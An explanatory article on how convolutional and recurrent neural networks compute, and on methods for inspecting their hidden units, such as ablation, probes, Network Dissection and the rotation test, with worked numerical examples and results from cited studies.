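# Convolutional and recurrent neural networks: how they work and why their internal representations are hard to inspect

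## Hidden units and what it means to inspect them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through successive layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, using examples. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) process images by applying the same small filters at every position and stacking the results in layers. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) process sequences, such as sentences or speech recordings, one element at a time, updating a vector of numbers that carries information forward. The best-known recurrent design is the long short-term memory network (LSTM).

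Anyone with a copy of such a network can print every number in it for any input, but it is much harder to say what those numbers represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability researchers try to find out what models learn, and with CNNs and RNNs they have usually started from the smallest part, the hidden unit.

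### Units and layers

A hidden unit, or neuron, is one number that the network computes on the way from input to output. The unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, b), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

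a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The result, a, is the unit's activation on that input.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a layer of three units without biases, with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The third unit has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its weighted sum is about −3.02, which ReLU sets to zero. The layer outputs the vector (0.67, 1.57, 0.00), and the layer's weights form a matrix with one row per unit.

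The nonlinearity makes it worthwhile to stack layers, because without it two layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one. It also discards information, since sums of −0.1 and −3 both become zero.

### What training rewards

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For classification, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.36; at a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30.

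Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe back-propagation, the standard method for computing these rates of change layer by layer from the output back to the input. They also explain that every layer but the last is called "hidden" because its outputs are not visible from outside the network.

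Hidden units affect the loss only through the network's output. Two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same loss, even if a person could label the units at a glance in only one of them.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested how much a network's accuracy depends on class-selective units, one kind of readable unit. They added a term to the loss that let them raise or lower selectivity during training. The term uses a class selectivity index, which takes a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and its average on all other classes, and divides the difference between the two by their sum. A unit that averages 3 on beds and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

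In a 20-layer CNN that classified small photographs into ten classes, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a second network, which classified a harder set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. So a CNN can classify well with hardly any units that single out one class. The index measures only one form of readability, though. A unit that responds to fur would score low because it would be active for cats, dogs and bears, yet it would have a short, clear description.

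### What each architecture shares

In the plain layer above, every unit has weights of its own. CNNs and RNNs both reuse weights, in different ways.

A CNN reuses the same weights across positions. LeNet-5, the network that LeCun and colleagues built to read handwritten digits, has 4,704 units in its first hidden layer, arranged in six grids of 28 by 28. Each unit sees only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, called its receptive field. All 784 units in a grid apply the same 25 weights and the same bias to their own patches, an operation called a convolution. The layer therefore has 122,304 connections but only 156 trained parameters. The shared weights form a filter, and the grid of its outputs is called a channel. This sharing saves a lot of work when inspecting the network, because whatever one unit in a channel detects, the others detect elsewhere in the image.

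Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" for a single position in the grid, while others use it for the whole channel. In most of the experiments described below, removing "a unit" from a CNN meant switching off a channel.

An RNN applies the same weights at every time step, so there is only one set of weights to study. At each step, it combines the new input with its previous hidden state, the vector of activations carried over from the step before. A unit's activation at a late step can therefore depend on everything the network has processed so far, and the same input can produce different activations depending on what came before it.

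### History and present use

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described the direct ancestor of the CNN, a layered network modelled on the visual cortex. All the cells in one plane had the same input weights at shifted positions and used the function now known as ReLU. The neocognitron learned without labels; LeCun and colleagues trained the same kind of structure with back-propagation, and LeNet-5 later read millions of bank checks. In 2012 AlexNet, a much larger CNN by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and made deep CNNs the standard tool for vision. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) gave a recurrent network memory by feeding the pattern of its hidden units back to those units at the next step. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which added a separate memory that could hold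 information over longer stretches. An early study of the hidden units in recurrent networks, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, reports that clusters in the hidden-layer patterns reflected the whole path the network had followed through a sequence, as far as that path mattered for predicting what came next.

In 2026 the field centres on transformers rather than CNNs or RNNs. Transformers let each position in a text draw directly on other positions. They dominate the language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and Barez and colleagues note that they are also the main subject of interpretability research. CNNs remain in use for image recognition, and some current language models still include recurrent layers. Researchers also use small CNNs and RNNs as test cases because these are among the few networks they can hope to explain completely.

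### Features, directions, probes and ablations

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at one orientation or the presence of fur. Training does not require the network to give each feature its own unit, although that would be the simplest arrangement.

A feature may instead correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. In Feucht and Bau's layer, with activations of 0.67, 1.57 and 0, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has the value 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.57, or about 1.66. A single unit is a special case, the direction with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. A layer can hold more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

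A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular unit, channel or direction. The researcher switches it off and measures how the output changes. Switching it off usually means setting its activation to zero, though one can also hold it at its average. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

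### Four standards of inspection

People who say they understand a unit may mean that they can name what it responds to, show by ablation that it matters, read from the weights how it works, or predict what it will do on untested inputs. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

Researchers usually name a hidden unit by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. This takes little effort, but the resulting name is a hypothesis, even though it often seems obvious. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the same method also yields plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activation space. They cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people gave very different meanings to the same direction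 depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

**Ablation.** A channel with a convincing name can matter very little. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One channel in its last convolutional layer was most active on pictures of beds.

For example, removing the bed channel lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. The channel therefore passes the naming test but, judged by overall accuracy, fails the ablation test. When Zhou and colleagues measured each class separately, however, they found that accuracy fell by 15% for bedrooms and by 23% for youth hostels. Such drops barely change overall accuracy, because a fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points.

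The example bears on a dispute over whether a unit's class selectivity predicts the damage from ablating it. Morcos and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.095) in a network for handwritten digits. In a CNN for small photographs the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units might mislead. Zhou and colleagues agreed about overall accuracy but found that selectivity did predict damage to individual classes.

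That prediction is unreliable, however. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation, about −0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the largest change in accuracy for any one class when the unit is removed. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. Results for language networks also conflict. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. It also cites a study in which removing a well-known "sentiment" unit had ambiguous effects.

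A failed ablation test is also inconclusive. If two channels detect beds and the network needs only one, removing either changes nothing. Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to single-unit ablation in general. Zhou and colleagues' data suggest that the network relies on several channels to recognize a class. Removing the five channels that mattered most to a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, whereas removing random channels made a negligible difference. The interpretation of any ablation result therefore depends on which output the researchers measured and what else in the network could have compensated for the removal.

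**Reading the weights.** Ablation can show that a unit matters, but finding out how it computes its output requires following the weights. This is easy in Feucht and Bau's layer, where the first unit mostly copies the third input, adds about one-third of the first input, and gives the second almost no weight. This reading is only useful if one already knows what the inputs represent, and in a deep network they are themselves hidden units that need explaining. A demanding way to test an explanation is to use it to build a replacement by hand and put that into the network. Sharkey and colleagues point to one case in which researchers did this for the curve detectors of a CNN.

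Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. If a channel detects beds, that description should let us predict how it will respond to a sofa bed, a mattress in a shop window or a bed seen from above, and which inputs will leave it inactive. Examples chosen because they activated the channel most strongly cannot test predictions of inactivity. Barez and colleagues propose a direct measure in which people predict a network's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and the success rate without it is subtracted from the rate with it.

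## How a convolutional network builds features layer by layer

### One layer

A convolutional layer takes a stack of number grids as input and produces another stack. In the first layer the input grids are the red, green and blue values of the image. In every later layer they are the channels of the layer before. Each output channel has its own filter, which contains one k × k grid of weights, called a kernel, for each input channel. To compute one output unit, the layer places the kernels over the same patch of every input channel, multiplies each weight by the number under it and adds up all the products:

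aₒ(r, t) = ReLU(bₒ + Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j wₒ,c(i, j) · x_c(s·r + i, s·t + j))

Here x_c is input channel c, r and t are the row and column of the output unit, and i and j run over the rows and columns of the kernel. The stride, s, is the number of pixels the kernel moves between one output unit and the next.

In a 5×5 single-channel image where every row is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), a dark area on the left meets a bright area on the right. A 3×3 kernel whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) moves across the image with a stride of 1, and no bias is added. At the leftmost position, each row of the patch is (0, 0, 1) and contributes −0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the three rows add up to 3. One step to the right, each row is (0, 1, 1) and the sum is again 3. At the last position, the patch is uniformly bright and the sum is 0. Every row of the output is therefore (3, 3, 0), and the positive values mark where the image turns from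 dark to bright. An edge from bright to dark would give −3, which ReLU sets to zero.

The output in this example is only three units wide because the kernel has to fit inside the image. This shrinkage adds up over many layers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which ten layers of 5×5 kernels shrink a 240×240 image to 200×200, removing 30% of it. Designers usually prevent this with padding, a border of zeros around the input. For an input n units wide with p zeros on each side, a kernel of width k and a stride of s, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the output width as ⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. A 3×3 kernel with one ring of padding and a stride of 1 keeps the image the same size, and a stride of 2 roughly halves its width and height.

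Pooling also shrinks the grids. A pooling layer slides a window over each channel separately and outputs one number for each window position, usually the maximum or the average of the activations in it. It has no weights. The most common version, max pooling over 2×2 windows with a stride of 2, keeps the largest activation in each block of four.

Convolutional layers need few weights because each unit reads only a small patch of the input and all the units in a channel share the same weights. Suppose a layer applies 64 filters of 3×3 to a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, with padding. The input contains 150,528 numbers and the output about 3.2 million. A fully connected layer, with a weight between every input number and every output unit, would need about 480 billion weights. Limiting each unit to its own 3×3 patch reduces this to about 87 million, and sharing weights within each channel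 reduces it to 64 × 3 × 9 = 1,728, plus 64 biases.

### How much of the image a unit depends on

A unit in the first layer depends on k × k pixels. In later layers the receptive field grows, and its width follows from the kernel sizes and strides. Neighbouring units in layer l − 1 have receptive fields that lie some number of pixels apart, and that number is the product of all the strides up to that layer. A unit in layer l reads k_l neighbours in a row, so its own receptive field is as wide as one of theirs plus k_l − 1 such steps:

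r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_(l−1), with r₀ = 1

Three 3×3 layers with a stride of 1 give 3, then 5, then 7 pixels. They cover the same 7×7 area as one layer of 7×7 kernels, but with C channels throughout they need 27C² weights instead of 49C², and they apply ReLU three times instead of once. VGG-16, a CNN that Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman published in 2014, consists almost entirely of such 3×3 layers with pooling in between. Its first layers show how strides speed up the growth:

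| Layer of VGG-16 | Kernel or window | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 24 |

By the thirteenth and last convolution the receptive field is 196 pixels wide.

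These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's value changes when one pixel changes slightly, and found that pixels near the edge of the receptive field have very little influence. This is because fewer paths connect them to the unit. In one dimension, with three layers of width 3 and all weights equal to one, the seven pixels in the receptive field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the unit. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel. With more layers, the pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve.

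For n such layers, the standard deviation of the curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 3×3 kernels, this is about 3.7 pixels after 20 layers and 7.3 after 80, while the full receptive field grows from 41 pixels to 161. The effective receptive field, the region that matters in practice, therefore grows only with the square root of depth. The proof covers networks without nonlinearities. Extending it to ReLU requires simplifying assumptions, but experiments with ReLU networks gave nearly the same shape.

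Training widens the effective receptive field, but it remains smaller than the theoretical one. In a network that labelled street scenes, Luo and colleagues calculated a theoretical receptive field of 505×505 pixels for the top layer. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, or roughly 7% of the theoretical area. A late unit therefore responds mainly to the middle of its receptive field.

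### What happens when the image shifts

If the edge in the 5×5 example moves one pixel to the right, every row of the image becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and every row of the output becomes (0, 3, 3). The output moves by the same amount as the input, a property called equivariance. A classifier's final output needs invariance, which means that it does not change when the input shifts, because a cat should be labeled a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Many CNNs try to achieve this by averaging each channel over all positions before the final classification. In the example, each output row adds up to 6 before and after the shift, so the average stays the same. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) proves that this averaging gives invariance in general if every stride is 1, ignoring what happens at the borders.

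Most CNNs use a stride greater than 1 in some layers, so shifting the input doesn't always just shift the output. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a short example. Max pooling with a window and stride of 2 turns the sequence (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1). If the sequence shifts by one place, wrapping around at the ends, the output becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which is not a shifted copy of the first output and has a different average. The cause is keeping only every second result, not taking the maximum, so a convolution with a stride of 2 has the same problem.

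Exact equivariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the combined stride. In a network with five pooling layers of stride 2, the shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels in each direction, which is true of one shift in 1,024. Zhang measured the internal activations of such a network and found that equivariance was perfect until the first pooling layer and fell further at each later one.

How often a small shift changes the predicted class depends on the test. Azulay and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift changed it up to 30% of the time, but they had shrunk the photographs and placed them on a black background, unlike anything in training. With ordinary crops, the rate was between 5% and 14% for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a later CNN, depending on the trained copy. Zhang reduced the problem by slightly blurring the activations before each subsampling step. With this change, ResNet-50 gave both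 images in a shifted pair the same label up to 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Hidden activations matter more than the label for inspecting a network, and they are less stable when the image shifts slightly. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of an image by one pixel and checked whether the closest of 1,300 images from the same class, judged by the network's final vector of activations, stayed the same. In ConvNeXt-L, a large CNN from 2022, the label stayed the same 97.9% of the time, but the closest image did so only 86.3% of the time. A unit's activation on one crop therefore depends on both what is in the picture and how the picture lines up with the strides.

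### Residual connections and parallel branches

In VGG-16 each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Kaiming He and colleagues changed this in 2015 with ResNet, whose layers form blocks with a residual, or skip, connection around them. The block computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its own input:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

The usual explanation, which *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) also gives, is that skip connections help by countering vanishing gradients. Back-propagation multiplies the rates of change of successive layers. If each of 50 layers multiplies the gradient signal by 0.8, about one part in 70,000 reaches the first layer. With a skip connection, a block's rate of change is 1 plus that of F, so part of the signal passes straight through.

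Skip connections also change what a channel contains. After ten blocks, a channel holds its starting value plus up to ten corrections, so explaining it means looking at every block that contributed. In the original ResNet, a ReLU follows each addition, which complicates the sum further. Luo and colleagues found that skip connections make the effective receptive field smaller, which makes sense because a path that skips a block also skips the kernels that would have brought in more pixels.

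Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, in 2014. It varies the kernel size within a layer instead. Each of its nine modules sends the same input through four parallel branches. One applies 1×1 kernels, which combine the channels at a single position. Two others apply 3×3 and 5×5 kernels, each after a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of channels. The fourth applies 3×3 max pooling and then 1×1 kernels. The module stacks the channels from all four branches into one output, so that the next module can combine small and large patterns.

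The 1×1 layers reduce the number of weights this requires. In the first module, 32 filters of 5×5 on 192 input channels would need 153,600 weights. Reducing the input to 16 channels first brings the total to 15,872. *MAPS* (2026), a set of test images for vision models, includes a list of standard networks and their accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AlexNet reaches 56.5% with 61 million parameters, and GoogLeNet reaches 69.8% with 6.6 million.

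Researchers have since catalogued InceptionV1's features, from curves to dog heads, in unusual detail. The branches affect this work because related features may be in one branch of a module or spread over several.

### ConvNeXt and the return of large kernels

ConvNeXt, which Zhuang Liu and colleagues published in 2022, is a ResNet rebuilt with ideas from vision transformers. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) lists the main changes. The kernels grow from 3×3 to 7×7, and a smoother function called GELU replaces ReLU. Layer normalization, which rescales each image's activations separately, replaces batch normalization, which uses statistics from a whole batch of images. *An updated efficient galaxy morphology classification model based on ConvNeXt encoding* (2025) describes the first layer, which cuts the image into non-overlapping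 patches by applying 4×4 kernels with a stride of 4.

The large kernels are practical because they are depthwise, so each one reads a single input channel and writes to a single output channel. In a layer of 96 channels, ordinary 7×7 kernels would need 451,584 weights, while depthwise ones need 4,704. Two layers of 1×1 kernels then mix the channels. The first quadruples the number of channels and the second reduces it again. This separation makes inspection easier because the depthwise weights only combine positions within a channel and the 1×1 weights only combine channels.

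According to *UniConvNet* (2025), ConvNeXt stopped improving with kernels larger than 7×7, although later designs reached 31×31 and 51×51 with special training methods. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difficulty with large kernels to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that moves every weight by about the same distance per step. Activations are mostly positive, so Adam tends to move all the weights in a kernel in the same direction. When they move together, one step can shift the output of a 31×31 kernel 961 times as far as that of a 1×1 kernel.

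Ding and colleagues stored each kernel during training as a sum of wave patterns, with a single number for its average, which cut that factor to 31. A small ConvNeXt with kernels from 13×13 to 31×31 improved from 80.43% to 81.22% on ImageNet. After training they converted the patterns back into kernels, so the finished network is an ordinary CNN.

### CNNs and vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, typically of 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a vector. This first step is itself a convolution whose stride equals its kernel size. Later layers use attention, which updates each patch's vector with information from all the others, weighted according to the content of both patches in each pair. The theoretical receptive field is therefore the whole image from the first attention layer on. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the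 number of patches, from about 38,000 for a 224×224 image to about a million for a 512×512 image.

On ImageNet the two kinds of network are close. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, updated the ViT with components from recent language models and compared it with ConvNeXt and with DeiT-III, an earlier ViT. For the largest models, on images of 384×384 pixels, they report:

| Network | Type | Parameters | Billion operations per image | Accuracy |
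|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 198 million | 101 | 85.5% |
| DeiT-III-L | ViT | 305 million | 191 | 85.4% |
| ViT-5-L | ViT | 305 million | 193 | 86.0% |

The new ViT leads by half a point but needs almost twice the computation. It also benefited from several years of refinements that nobody applied to the ConvNeXt in the comparison.

*DINOv3* (2025), a family of image models from Meta, allows a fairer comparison in one respect, because its smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts learned by imitating the same large model. On a cleaned-up version of the ImageNet labels, the base-sized ViT scored 89.3% using 216 billion operations, and the base-sized ConvNeXt scored 89.2% using 81 billion. The ViT was clearly better at assigning a category to every pixel of a scene, scoring 51.8 against 46.3. But the large model was also a ViT, which may have made it easier for another ViT to imitate.

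CNNs often do better than ViTs on specialized tasks. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) reports that a DINOv3 ConvNeXt was substantially better than DINOv3 ViTs at finding changes between satellite images, even when the ViTs had trained on satellite images and the ConvNeXt had not. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a ConvNeXt had the best result in all seven comparisons, though its lead over a ViT at the same resolution was a point or less.

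The amount of training data explains part of the pattern. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared two object detectors of about equal size on aerial photographs. The CNN led by 11 points on one dataset, and the gap was smaller on a larger one. The survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes the same trend for classification, where ResNets do better when trained on smaller datasets and ViTs overtake them as the data grows. A CNN's design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image, while a ViT has to learn most of this from examples.

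ViTs are also more sensitive than standard CNNs to small shifts of the image, according to Michaeli and Soudry (2025) in *Alias-Free ViT*. They redesigned a ViT's attention and subsampling, which raised the share of predictions that stay the same after a random shift from 91.4% to 99.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Training can also narrow the gap with CNNs. In Shifman and Weiss's test, the older model DINOv2, a ViT trained on a very large collection of images, gave the same label after a one-pixel shift 97.6% of the time, almost as often as ConvNeXt-L.

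### Depth and inspection

The first layer of a CNN is easy to inspect because its weights apply directly to pixels. For example, a kernel with rows of (−1, 0, 1) detects a change from dark to bright. A unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 4,608 weights, nine for each of 512 input channels, and none of them applies directly to a pixel. Its value is the result of thirteen layers of weighted sums and ReLUs, and depends on up to 38,416 pixels.

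Multiplying the layers' weights together does not show what a unit responds to. Suppose one channel has the kernel from the example and a second has its mirror image, with rows of (1, 0, −1). A unit in the next layer adds the two channels with weights of 1 and 1. Because ReLU removes the negative values, the unit responds to a vertical edge in either direction. Its own weights show only that it adds two channels. Combining the kernels without ReLU cancels them to zero, so the unit appears not to respond to the image at all. One can calculate an exact set of pixel weights for any single image, but a different image switches different ReLUs on and off and so yields a different set.

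The unit is easy to explain once we know that its inputs detect dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges. Explaining a unit in the thirteenth layer likewise requires explaining the twelve layers below it.

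## What individual convolutional units respond to

Tracing a late unit's weights back to the pixels takes a lot of work, so many researchers instead show the network thousands of photographs and record where in each one the unit is active. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this with a procedure that gives every channel a label and a score.

### Scoring a channel against labelled pixels

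The procedure needs images with labels for individual pixels. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each channel, the steps are:

1. Run the network on every image and record the channel's activation at every position.
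2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of every concept.

The comparison uses a measure called intersection over union (IoU). If M is the set of pixels the channel marks in an image and L the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

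IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where both sums run over the images. Suppose there are two images and the concept is "tree". In the first, the tree covers 6 pixels and the channel marks 4, of which 3 are on the tree, so the union is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. In the second, the tree covers 2 pixels and the channel marks 2 others, so the overlap is 0 and the union is 4. The score is (3 + 0)/(7 + 4), or about 0.27.

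The channel takes the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. This cut-off is low, since an overlap of 8% is enough if the marked and labelled regions are equally large. But the strict threshold in step 2 keeps scores down. If trees fill 5% of the image area and a channel marks only 0.5% of it, the channel cannot score more than 0.1 even if every mark is on a tree. Among the best detectors in the study, a train unit in a 152-layer ResNet scored 0.29 and a house unit in VGG-16 scored 0.07. Changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

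### Concepts at each depth

A longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks down the units of an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene. The table counts the units for which people had written a description that other people then confirmed:

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
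|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All described units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colours and textures account for nearly all the described units in the first layer, and objects account for more than half of those in the last. Even in the last layer, people could not agree on a description for about a quarter of the units. The automatic labels did less well than the written ones. Raters accepted the automatic labels for 37% of the described units in the first layer and 71% in the last.

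The concepts that units detect also depend on the network's training task. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because recognizing a scene involves recognizing several objects. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Deeper architectures generally matched more concepts, with ResNet ahead of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

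### The rotation test

Labelling single units makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of units. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units in high layers were not easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At every image position, they multiplied the vector of 256 activations by a random rotation matrix, Q, which produced 256 new channels, each a weighted mixture of all the old ones.

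Rotating a layer's output loses no information. If f(x) is the output, Q is the rotation matrix and g is the rest of the network, then g(f(x)) = g(QᵀQ f(x)), so the later layers can undo the rotation by first applying the transpose Qᵀ. For example, if unit a responds to fur and unit b to wheels, a 45° rotation gives u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2. Fur alone (a = 2, b = 0) and wheels alone (a = 0, b = 2) both give u ≈ 1.41, so u has no simple label, but a later layer can still recover the fur signal exactly as (u − v)/√2.

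After the full rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues also checked accuracy in a version of AlexNet that classifies 365 kinds of scene by retraining the layers above the rotated one. The network's accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

So training had made single units unusually easy to label, although accuracy did not require it. This is probably because ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes single units different from mixtures of units. Batch normalization weakened the effect. An AlexNet that used it had far fewer detectors but slightly higher accuracy (50.5% against 50.0%). The researchers suspect that the rescaling in batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the activations.

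The test compares units only with random directions, so it does not show that units are the best directions to study. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies the same scoring to directions found by algorithms. In one comparison on Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1, directions learned with the paper's own method matched 208 distinct concepts, while directions from principal component analysis, which follow the largest variations in the activations, matched 50.

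### Removing units and switching them on

A match with labelled pixels is only a correlation. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) followed up in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by testing what units do in a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. They replaced the human labels with those of a segmentation network, which assigns a concept to each pixel, and raised the share of marked positions to 1%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

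For each scene class, they then ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from all others. Guessing would get 50% on this test. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing groups of units had these effects:

| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
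|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only about 3.6 points. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers chose the 20 units by how much their removal hurt accuracy, although they measured the final effect on new images. The more informative results are that 20 of the 512 units account for most of the network's ability to recognize a class, and that the labels of the top ski-resort units make sense.

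The same study also switched units off and on in an image generator, the half of a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures without labels. In a GAN that drew churches, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. The walls and windows behind the trees appeared in their place. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky.

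This is stronger evidence than a label alone, because changing the units changed the objects in the picture. However, the units were changed in groups of 20, and nearly half of the tree area remained. A single unit can also account for only some instances of an object. In a GAN that drew kitchens, the activation of one window unit correctly predicted whether a picture would contain a large window 78.2% of the time, but the generator often drew windows when that unit was not active.

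### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity hardly predicts how much damage ablating it does, which seems to contradict these results. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, too, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about many classes.

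As with AlexNet's bed channel, most of the conflict comes from measuring overall performance instead of performance on single classes. Even the 20 units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts would look unimportant by the overall measure. When Zhou and colleagues removed a waterfall unit from AlexNet, accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

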